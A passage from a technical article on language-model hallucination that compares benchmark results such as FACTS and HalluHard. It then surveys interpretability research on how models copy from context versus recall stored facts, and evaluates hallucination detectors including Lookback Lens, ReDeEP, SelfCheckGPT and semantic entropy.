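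Grading closed-book answers is easier because the judge only has to compare a short reply with a reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the reference answers, which might have given Google's models an advantage. However, people checked the drafts, and a panel that included o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking.

The selection of questions matters more, because a closed-book question could enter the test only if five models had failed it, while the grounding prompts went through no such filter. Claude 4.5 Opus's scores of 62.1% on grounding and 30.6% on closed-book questions therefore don't mean that it is twice as good at using a supplied text as at recalling facts. The filter probably also lowers small models' scores the most, because it removes the easier questions that they could have answered.

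In the grounding test, a single unsupported claim fails a whole answer. Nie and colleagues likewise failed a whole chain of reasoning for one unfaithful sentence. A model could therefore lose many points just by writing more.

Formatting rules can push a model in the same direction. In one prompt, the model must say which famous economists a document mentions, using headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. If the document names an economist only in passing, the model may have to fill some of the bullets from memory.

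A different test of both abilities shows how much the scores depend on such choices. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong gave GPT-5 (Thinking) 72 points for avoiding factual errors and 100 for faithfulness, while GPT-5 scored 69.6% for grounding on FACTS. The Hong Kong test also counts formatting errors and ignored instructions as faithfulness errors, which should make a perfect score harder to get, so its tasks were probably easier.

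None of these explanations rules out a real difference between reading and recall. Measuring that difference would require asking about the same facts twice, first closed-book and then with a document, as in the diagnostic procedure. The two parts of FACTS use unrelated questions.

### Tests that need both

The search part of FACTS has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory. One asks for the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave a special designation to a drug identified only by a database number. All models use the same search engine, which makes their scores comparable.

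The scores range from 60.0% to 83.8%, much closer together than in the closed-book part, where they range from 15.8% to 76.4%. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly closed-book and scored 67.9% with search. The two parts use different questions, so the increase doesn't measure how much search helped, but a model's own knowledge seems to matter less once it can look things up.

A wrong answer in the search part can have many causes. For example, a model asked for the sum of three boxers' birth years can fail by searching badly, misreading a page or adding incorrectly, and the score doesn't show which happened. The picture questions have a similar problem. A model that assigned a butterfly to the wrong genus might have misperceived the insect or not known the right genus. The best score in the picture part was 46.9%.

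### HalluHard checks each claim against its source

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, separates some of these causes by requiring citations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three answers.

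Outside programming, the judge samples five claims from each answer and checks them in three steps:

1. It looks for the cited source and compares the details of the citation with the real record.
2. It fetches the text of the source, including PDF files, and selects the passages most relevant to the claim.
3. It decides whether the source fully supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. For example, one claim cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, which the test excludes. For code, the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and the whole answer fails if it contains even one.

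The resulting rates include citation errors as well as false statements. HalluHard counts a true statement as a hallucination if it is credited to the wrong paper, and does the same for a correct description of a real paper if the citation contains a mistake. The judge once rejected a citation because it ended on page 644 instead of 645. On a set of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with the consensus of two postgraduate students on 97.0% of the citations and 87.9% of the content.

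These are the hallucination rates for two models from late 2025, first without web search and then with it:

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% |

Search helped greatly with research papers and medical guidelines. The small increases for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and Opus on programming could be due to chance. Larger and newer models generally did better than smaller or older ones in the same family. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2, lowering its rate on legal cases from 46.4% to between 25.7% and 33.5%, but more reasoning wasn't consistently better. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Opus.

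In the three fields with citations, hallucinations became more common in later answers. Each answer depends on the whole conversation before it, including the model's own mistakes. In research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect citations in a model's first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. These citations began as knowledge errors, but they were by then in the prompt, so repeating them was faithful to the context. In programming, hallucinations became less common over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

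### What web search does to the mix of errors

For research papers, Fan and colleagues report citation failures and content failures separately. The judge automatically counts a failed citation as a content failure too, since a claim can't be checked against a source that wasn't found. Subtracting the first figure from the second therefore gives the approximate share of claims that cite a real source but misstate its content:

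| Model | Citation fails | Content fails | Real source, wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |

Without search, whatever a model writes about a paper comes from its weights, so an invented title and a false account of a real paper are both knowledge errors. With search, the titles of real papers appear in the prompt, so the model no longer has to rely on its weights for which papers exist. This is why citation failures fell so sharply in both models.

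GPT-5.2-thinking misstated the content of a real source in about 46% of its claims without search and about 45% with it. If search gave it the relevant text, many of the errors it made with search were misreadings rather than failures of memory. It did improve in one respect. Many more of its claims had a real source with search, and the share of those claims with wrong content fell from about 64% to 48%. For Opus, that share fell from about 74% to 24%.

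Some of the remaining errors may not be misreadings, because the models may not have seen the full papers. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and Fan and colleagues report that the models couldn't open PDFs directly from the links in search results. A model might have seen only a title and a few lines, and supplied the paper's findings from memory. The judge could download the full PDF, so it sometimes compared the claim with text that the model had never received.

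Such a claim goes beyond the supplied text, so it is a reading error if the task was to report only what the search found. But its false content came from the model's stored knowledge or a guess, so the remedy would be to supply the paper rather than to improve the model's reading. A log of the pages each model opened would show which claims were about text in the prompt. The published failure rates don't separate these errors from true misreadings, so the share of true misreadings among the 45% is unknown.

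The comparison between the two models has the same weakness. Claude Opus cited more encyclopaedia pages, and GPT cited more research papers. Encyclopaedia pages are easier to open and often state things more plainly, so Opus may have made fewer errors because it chose easier sources. Giving both models the text of the same pages would show whether Opus also reads sources more accurately.

### Results from 2026

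Different models also led the grounding and closed-book parts of FACTS in 2026. According to the newsletter writer Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led the grounding part in March with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the closed-book part with 78.9% and the search part with 85.6%. The best grounding score had risen by only two points since December.

Further gains in grounding may be hard to detect. In the comparison with human ratings, the two judges wrongly rejected 17% and 27% of the faithful answers. At the same error rates, a model that was always faithful would score only about 78% on the leaderboard. GPT-5.2 is already close to that, although the judges' error rates may well differ for its answers.

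Developers also report both kinds of error in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, lists "input hallucination" among the behaviours that an automated audit looked for. Three separate benchmarks measured factual hallucinations without web search. The audit and the benchmarks use different scales, so the results can't show whether the model was better at reading or at recall.

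In a July 2026 card, Anthropic reported a surprising number of closed-book cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. If that score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, as AA-Omniscience's does, the additional wrong answers slightly outnumbered the additional correct ones. The closed-book part of FACTS does not penalize wrong answers, so the same change would have raised the score there.

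## What happens inside the model when it copies and when it recalls

Test scores and altered prompts show which answer a model gives, but not how it arrived at that answer. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its output, measure and change the model's internal computation. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses a typical prompt, which states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital of Poland is. A model that answers "London" has copied from the prompt, while one that answers "Warsaw" has recalled a stored fact.

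### The two routes on one prompt

Besides its attention heads, every layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to the list of numbers at that position, which researchers call the residual stream. If *x* is this list, *a* the combined output of the heads and *m* the output of the MLP, layer *l* computes:

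*x*ₗ = *x*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Since each part only adds to the list, a researcher can examine its contribution separately.

Geva and colleagues (2023) described recall as a sequence of steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In the Polish example, the steps are:

1. At the word "Poland", MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts related to the country, such as its language and its capital.
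2. Information about the question, here that it asks for a capital, reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model will produce its answer.
3. Attention heads in later layers carry the matching fact from "Poland" to the last position, which raises the score of "Warsaw".

Later work broadly supports the earlier findings on the role of the MLPs. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (*Look Before You Leap*, 2026) switched off the MLPs in several neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. The drop was largest at layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. It was more spread out in Qwen2.5-7B, so "middle layers" is only a rough description of where the effect occurs.

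Attention heads can also do some of the recalling. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. One head carries a country's name to the last position and can also convert it into the name of the capital. This head still produced some capitals when it received only the numbers that represent the country's name before the first layer.

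Copying starts from the word "London" instead of "Poland":

1. A head in an early layer adds to each word some information about the word before it.
2. Once the model has begun its answer with "The capital of Poland is", a later head uses this information to find the word that followed "is" the first time.
3. That head carries "London" to the last position and raises its score.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) described heads of this kind and named them induction heads. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 prompts that contained a false statement and found that these heads work best when the prompt repeats its own wording. GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 0.1–4.1% of cases when the false statement and the sentence to complete had the same structure, and in 2.6–21.9% when the structures differed.

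A real annual report seldom gives the opening year in the same words as the question. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu et al., 2024) found attention heads that can copy a relevant passage out of a long text even when the wording differs. These "retrieval heads" made up less than 5% of all heads. Removing them caused models to miss facts in the text and make up answers, while removing other heads at random did little harm.

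### How researchers measure and change a component

Most of the experiments on copying and recall use variants of these techniques:

- **Logit lens:** A model ends by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix that gives every word a score, or logit. Researchers apply the same matrix to the output of a single head. If "London" scores higher than "Warsaw", the head favours copying.
- **Ablation:** Researchers set a component's output to zero and see how the answer changes. They can also multiply the output by some factor to strengthen, weaken or reverse it.
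- **Activation patching:** Researchers run the model on two prompts and insert a component's output from the first run into the second. If the second run now gives the first prompt's answer, the component carried information that determined it.

The logit lens only shows which tokens a component seems to promote, and it can mislead in early layers. Ablation and patching test cause and effect, but changing one layer also changes the input to every later layer.

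### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues used the logit lens to score all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, an open research model. They picked one "memory head", which favoured the real capital, and one "in-context head", which favoured the city in the prompt. The unmodified model copied the city in 26% of 62,992 prompts and recalled the capital in 43%. When they multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, the model copied the city in 86% and recalled the capital in 4%.

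The negative factor makes the head subtract what it would normally add, rather than just switching it off, which lowers the score of "Warsaw". The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally does. Strengthening the head raised recall only from 43% to 50%.

The memory head also seems to deal mainly with geography, since many of the words it promotes most strongly are geographical terms. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to false statements on many subjects, the model gave fewer copied answers as well as fewer remembered ones.

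Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested more subjects with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used only statements that the model completed correctly when the prompt left out the false version. GPT-2 small copied the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Several attention heads favoured the false answer, while two heads made up about 70% of the heads' total contribution to favouring the true one.

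They then increased the weight that those two heads gave to the false word fivefold. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that share from 30% to 50%.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin et al., 2024) introduces PH3, a method for controlling whether a model relies on its memory or its context. PH3 uses a form of patching to identify memory heads and context heads, then removes one group so that the model favours the other source. It works well on some models. In a later test on Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of true answers after a false sentence from 25.9% to 82.0%.

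### Do memory heads remember anything?

Ortu and colleagues found that the two heads in GPT-2 small that favour the true answer, "Apple", attend mostly to "Google" and not to "iPhone". These heads favour "Apple" only by lowering the score of "Google", without raising the score of "Apple" itself.

The heads might suppress a word because it contradicts a stored fact, or they might suppress the copying of any word. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should do no harm. But with the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B each gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general.

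Many of the "recalled" answers were also in the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as with the product "Apple A5". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts and only 23% of the others, so about 84% of its true answers came from prompts that contained them. The problem is smaller for Pythia-6.9B. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer, and in the rest the change still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

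Some heads also behave differently depending on the subject. One head in Pythia-6.9B favours copying when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect is close to zero, so a search over all subjects together would miss it.

### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested the small model Gemma-2b on the same facts with two kinds of conflicting context. One was a single sentence that gave a false capital, and the other was a coherent passage that argued for it. They removed attention heads one at a time and selected the four whose removal most increased the probability of the copied answer after the single sentence. After the passage, removing two of these four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of those two raised the probability by 13 percentage points with the single sentence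 and lowered it by 17 with the passage.

Li and colleagues call these four heads "context heads", although removing a context head should make copying less likely. By the usual definition, they acted as memory heads in the single-sentence test. Two of them switched roles when the false claim became longer and more persuasive.

The heads' effects don't add up, either. With the false passage, removing the most useful head raised the probability of the true answer from 3% to 12%, and removing three raised it to 24%, but removing ten raised it only to 14%. A likely reason is that removing an early head changes what the later ones do.

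Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE to avoid this. It runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of heads that had a consistent effect in every kind of conflict, and the second run adds scaled copies of those outputs. The table gives the average share of true answers over six types of fact, such as capitals, athletes' sports and authors of books:

| Model and method | No false text | False sentence | False passage |
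|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2b with PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2b with JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, unchanged | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with PH3 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama-2-7B with JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

In the last row, Llama-2-7B almost never gave the true answer after a false passage, but with JuICE it gave the true answer about as often as with no false text. The passage had kept the model from using its stored facts but hadn't erased them. This matters for diagnosis because a model that repeats a false document may still have the correct fact stored.

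The success of JuICE limits the conclusion about changing roles, because it shows that some heads have the same effect across conflicts. The method depends on finding such heads, and Li and colleagues found enough of them. Heads they selected using only facts about capitals also worked for the other types of fact. But identifying these heads requires testing with more than one kind of conflict.

Li and colleagues also show mathematically how a single head can do both jobs. In their simplified model, one head gives weight to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact. It then turns each into a candidate answer. Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ determine how much weight the head gives to the copied word and to the subject, and let *C*₃ and *C*₄ be the strengths with which it promotes the copied answer and the remembered one. The model recalls the fact if

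exp(*C*₁) · *C*₃ < exp(*C*₂) · *C*₄

and copies otherwise. The same head thus looks like a memory head or a context head depending on which side is larger. They prove that ordinary training can produce such a head, though only for a model far simpler than a real one.

Two studies of GPT-2 small together suggest that real attention heads can also serve both copying and recall. Ortu and colleagues list head 0 in layer 10 among those that most strongly favour the copied answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* identifies the same head as one that carries the country's name forward when the model recalls a capital. The head may simply carry forward whichever word it gives the most weight.

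Clear specialisation among attention heads may also be less common in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Ortu and colleagues' findings on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

### One direction that controls the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the place in the model that determines which source it uses, rather than for heads that favour one answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. They fine-tuned the model on this task and counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions.

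Activation patching suited this set-up well because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction. Inserting the output of the attention heads in layers 12–16 from one run into the other was enough to switch the answer. The copied answer still had a low probability at that depth and became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers must have passed on something about the instruction, not the answer itself.

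Minder and colleagues then searched layer 16 for a single direction that represents the choice of source. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, *u*, and the residual stream *h* contains some amount of it. They replaced that amount with a chosen value *c*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

Setting *c* to 6 should make the model copy, and setting it to −6 should make it recall. The prompt no longer included the instruction, so only *c* indicated which source to use. The fine-tuned model got 83% of the pairs right, compared with 95% with the written instruction and no intervention.

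A search like this can find a direction that forces the desired answer even if the model never normally uses it. Two results make that less likely. The same direction worked in the version of the model without fine-tuning, which got 73% of the pairs right. Versions of the model that followed the written instructions better also had a larger gap between their values along this direction for the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. Minder and colleagues found directions with a similar effect in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B.

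Even here, the remembered answer and the copied one seem to arrive by partly separate routes. Different layers bring in the two answers, but layer 24 is necessary for both. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 supplies one or the other depending on the signal from layer 16.

The direction may partly reflect obedience to instructions in general, because every pair of prompts contrasted two instructions. Minder and colleagues leave this question for future work. The models did better when the prompt stated the answer outright than when they had to use the text as one step in a calculation. Changing which source a model relies on doesn't help if it already relies on the text but takes the wrong date from it.

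### Is copying easier to induce than recall?

Yu and colleagues could increase copying far more than recall. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, report a similar asymmetry in Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B. They paired facts with false answers to make 7,642 combinations and had a model write two sentences for each. The first sentence presented the false answer as true, for example that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The second mentioned the false answer in an unrelated remark, in this case one about gardening. They subtracted the average activations for the first kind of sentence from those for the second to get a vector that should make the model rely less on the text.

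Making a model recall despite a relevant false sentence required adding 30 times this vector, while making it copy from a vague, unrelated sentence required subtracting only three times the vector. A change at the subject, the false answer or the last position could start copying, with little effect on the fluency of the output. Only a change at the false answer restored recall, and it made the output less fluent. After that change, the heads gave less weight to the false answer and more to the subject.

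Copying was easier to induce in the sense that it took a smaller push and did less damage, but it worked less often than restoring the true answer. On questions from PopQA, the best setting for Gemma2-2B restored the true answer in 66% of cases and induced copying in 34%. For OLMo-2-1B, the figures were 25% and 15%.

The prompt may also have contributed. It instructed the models to copy the shortest exact answer from the text, and to use their own knowledge only if there was none, so recalling a fact when the text had a relevant sentence meant going against the instruction as well as the text. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped the result. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry without it. But JuICE restored nearly all of Llama-2-7B's stored facts after false passages, so how hard it is to induce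 recall also depends on the method.

The surrounding words can affect whether a model copies or recalls as much as any intervention. *Memory vs. Context?* repeated the capital-city experiment with 47,299 prompts on 31 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Rewording the question changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Putting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised copying in Pythia-2.8b from 29% to 93%. The same prose reduced copying by up to 39 percentage points in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

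Post-training didn't have a consistent effect either. On average across six types of fact, it lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. A head or direction found in a base model may therefore play a different role in the chat model trained from it.

In every model family, the logit lens showed the scores of the two answers separating clearly only in the second half of the layers. This fits the patching results, but the logit lens shows only when the preference becomes visible, not which parts of the model produce it. The experiment also showed that labelling answers as copied or recalled can mislead. Small models almost never gave a book's author from memory, because they had never learned who it was. Ortu and colleagues avoided this mistake by using a closed-book check.

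### Two mechanisms or shared parts?

There is better evidence that copying and recall follow two routes than that they use two separate sets of parts. Information about Warsaw comes from the position of "Poland", and information about London from the position of "London". Interventions at these positions have different effects, and different layers bring the answers together. But the two routes share at least some heads and layers, and a change in the text can reverse what a head does. "Memory head" and "context head" therefore describe how a head behaved in a certain test, and showing that the label holds more generally takes several kinds of test.

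Artificial facts probably make parts of a model look more specialised than they are. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicts between two stored facts, with no supplied text. They trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about a detail such as their university. They also used conflicting statements about real subjects. Patching layer 44 of GPT-2 XL changed the answer in 21.4% of the invented cases but only 9.4% of the real ones. Attention heads that favoured one of the competing facts were also much more common for invented people. Pham and colleagues found no heads that resolved conflicts in general.

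Most of the models in these experiments are small, with between 117 million and 9 billion parameters. *Memory vs. Context?* included larger ones, but only observed their layers without changing them. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B differ in how specialised their heads are, so findings may not carry over to the much larger commercial models of 2026.

The short answers in these studies are a more serious limitation. Ortu and colleagues used only single-token answers, as did Farahani and colleagues when they traced attention. A summary contains hundreds of tokens, and the model can switch between copying and recalling from one word to the next. A sentence may take a company's name from the report being summarized and its founding year from memory. The model can also copy from its own earlier sentences.

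Nearly all of these experiments also set a false statement against a stored fact. They help to explain memory overrides, but many reading errors have another cause. If an annual report mentions both 1987 and 1978 and the model picks the wrong one, it may have copied accurately from the wrong line. Patching studies of that error would need prompts that contain both candidate answers, neither of which is in the model's memory.

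### Using internal signals to detect reading errors

A detector doesn't need a full account of the mechanism, only a signal that differs between faithful and unfaithful answers. Chuang and colleagues (2024) built one from attention alone in *Lookback Lens*. For every head and every new token, they calculate the "lookback ratio":

lookback ratio = *A*(text) / (*A*(text) + *A*(answer))

*A*(text) is the average weight the head gives to tokens in the supplied text, and *A*(answer) is the average weight it gives to tokens the model has already written. A ratio near 1 means the head draws mostly on the supplied text. A simple classifier takes each head's average ratio over a stretch of the answer and learns from labelled examples how much each head matters.

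The classifier did about as well as detectors that used the model's full internal states. A version trained on a model with 7 billion parameters also worked on one with 13 billion without retraining. Chuang and colleagues then used the classifier to choose among candidate continuations as the model generated text, which reduced hallucinations by 9.6% in one summarisation task.

A high ratio doesn't by itself show that a model is following the text. The two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress copying put most of their attention on the word they suppress. The classifier can allow for this because it learns a separate weight for each head, which can be negative. But if heads change roles when the text becomes longer or more persuasive, weights learned on one kind of document may be wrong for another.

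Sun and colleagues (2024) measure both routes in *ReDeEP*, a hallucination detector for systems that answer from search results. The copying score measures how similar the model's internal representation of the word it is writing is to that of the parts of the supplied text that certain attention heads weight most. The recall score uses the logit lens to measure how much an MLP changes the probabilities of the possible next words. An answer is more suspect if the recall score is high and the copying score is low. They found this pattern in hallucinated answers, with the high recall scores mainly in later layers.

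In principle, ReDeEP can help explain an error as well as flag it, because a high recall score suggests that stored knowledge contributed to the error. But the score measures how much an MLP contributes, not whether that contribution is false. A model also needs its weights for grammar and correct background knowledge. Ryu and colleagues found that switching off the relevant MLPs had large effects on both correct and invented names and numbers, although extreme effects were more common for invented ones. A detector of this kind can therefore flag a model's correct explanation of a term that the text leaves undefined, which is a false alarm unless the user wanted nothing beyond the text.

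Both detectors also require access to the model's internal states, so someone who uses a commercial model through a website or an ordinary API can't calculate either score.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Without supplied text, a model must either recall a fact or abstain. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that separate known from unknown names in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a film, city, song or athlete as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

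Across all four categories, some features were active mainly for known names and others mainly for unknown ones. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the chat model refuse to answer questions about real athletes, while strengthening a known-name feature made it answer questions about people who don't exist. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so chat training seems to have adapted signals that were already there. These features also affected how much later attention heads attended to the name, which links them to the last step of recall.

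*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model claimed he played chess.

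The default refusal can fail when a name is familiar to the model but it can't recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. His name had apparently suppressed the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. This fits what Fan and colleagues suggest, that models guess about obscure real titles because the titles look familiar.

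The explanation is plausible but hasn't been shown to hold generally. Anthropic reports that its feature-tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Both studies also asked questions without supplying a text, so they don't show why the small Gemma model that Joren and colleagues tested gave far more wrong answers when given a text that didn't contain the answer. A relevant text might make a subject look familiar and suppress the refusal in the same way. Researchers could test this by measuring the familiar-name features for an invented person, first without a text and then with one that mentions the person but leaves out the answer.

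## Comparing several answers to the same question

A self-consistency check needs only the model's answers, unlike Lookback Lens and ReDeEP. The tester asks the model the same question several times and chooses one answer or rejects them all based on how well they agree. Because models pick words with some randomness, a model that hasn't stored the year a company opened may answer 1991, then 1984, then 2003, while one that has stored it firmly will probably repeat the same year.

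### Choosing an answer and flagging a doubtful one

In majority voting, which researchers call "self-consistency", the model works through a problem several times and the software returns the most common final answer, even if fewer than half of the attempts reached it. Bahuguna (2026) argues in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* that this is not a safe way to gain accuracy, though it is usually treated as one.

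SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, flags doubtful statements instead. It takes one answer as the main one, samples several others and checks each sentence of the main answer against them. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 such detectors. In one of their versions of SelfCheckGPT, a small model estimates the probability that a sample contradicts a sentence. With *K* samples, the score of an answer is:

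score = max over sentences *j* of (1/*K*) Σₖ P(sample *k* contradicts sentence *j*)

One sentence that most of the samples contradict is thus enough to make the whole answer suspect.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the spread, so a small model checks whether two answers imply each other and, if they do, puts them in the same group. If group *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the answers, the semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it, is:

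*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

*H* is 0 if all the answers mean the same. With ten samples it can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when natural logarithms are used). *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Grouped by meaning, Toronto has a share of 1/2 and the other two cities 1/4 each, so *H* is 1.04. The capital is Ottawa, so the high value correctly indicates that the answers are unreliable, while majority voting would have returned Toronto.

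### Two invented cases

Suppose that a model gives the possible answers to two questions with the following probabilities:

| Invented data | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answers | Six with 0.1 each | One with 0.6, one with 0.1 |
| Chance that a single answer is right | 40% | 30% |
| Chance that a vote among ten is right | about 76% | about 15% |
| Chance that a vote among thousands is right | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
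| Semantic entropy | 1.75 nats | 0.90 nats |

In case A, voting finds the right answer because the wrong votes are split among different answers. Voting makes an error more likely in case B, where a single answer has a 30% chance of being right but a vote among three has only about a 25% chance, and larger votes do even worse.

Entropy is misleading in both cases. Rejecting every answer with entropy above 1 nat would discard the correct result of the vote in case A and keep the wrong one in case B. Entropy also ranks the risk of error for single answers incorrectly, because case B has lower entropy but a higher risk, 70% against 60%. Entropy reveals an error only if the model's wrong answers differ from each other.

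Case B seems to be common on hard questions. Bahuguna had two small models each answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because the gains were fewer but larger. Many of the losses must have been small, since a model that gets a question right one time in ten can lose at most ten percentage points on it.

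Agreement was also a poor guide to which votes to trust. On the questions where the answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Current models do much better on these questions, but their most likely answer will still be wrong on some questions.

### An experiment on both kinds of error

In November 2025, Hajji and colleagues tested detectors on knowledge errors and reading errors separately. They used six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model answered every question once with almost no randomness and ten times with high randomness. The researchers computed semantic entropy from the ten high-randomness answers.

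For knowledge errors, they used two sets from HalluLens, the short Wikipedia questions and the questions about things that don't exist. For reading errors, they used three sets:

- questions from SQuAD 2.0 whose passage lacks the answer
- FaithEval passages that contradict common knowledge
- FaithEval passages that contradict themselves

Each detector was measured by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

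On the knowledge sets, semantic entropy beat every other method, including those that use word probabilities or attention. On the reading sets, it did poorly, as did the other methods that compare samples. These are some of the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on the self-contradictory passages:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.504 |
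| Score using attention to the previous token | 0.709 |
| Score using attention to the input | 0.722 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.469, meaning it made wrong answers look slightly less suspect than right ones. One possible reason is that a wrong reply is often just a name, while the right reply, that the passage contradicts itself, can be worded in many ways that the grouping step may fail to recognise as equivalent.

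Reading errors can easily repeat across samples because the randomness enters only after the model has computed the next word's probabilities from the same prompt. Suppose the model takes 1978 from the wrong line of the annual report and gives it a probability of 0.95, with 0.05 for the correct 1987. Nearly all the samples will then contain 1978, and the entropy is only 0.20 nats. A memory override has the same effect, since the model recalls one particular date. When the model has no date to copy or recall, many years are about equally plausible and the samples vary widely.

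The attention score is less impressive than it looks in the table. Hajji and colleagues chose one of its settings to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they tested it on, which inflates its result. Attention to the previous token alone gave an AUROC of 0.709, so attention to the input added only 0.013.

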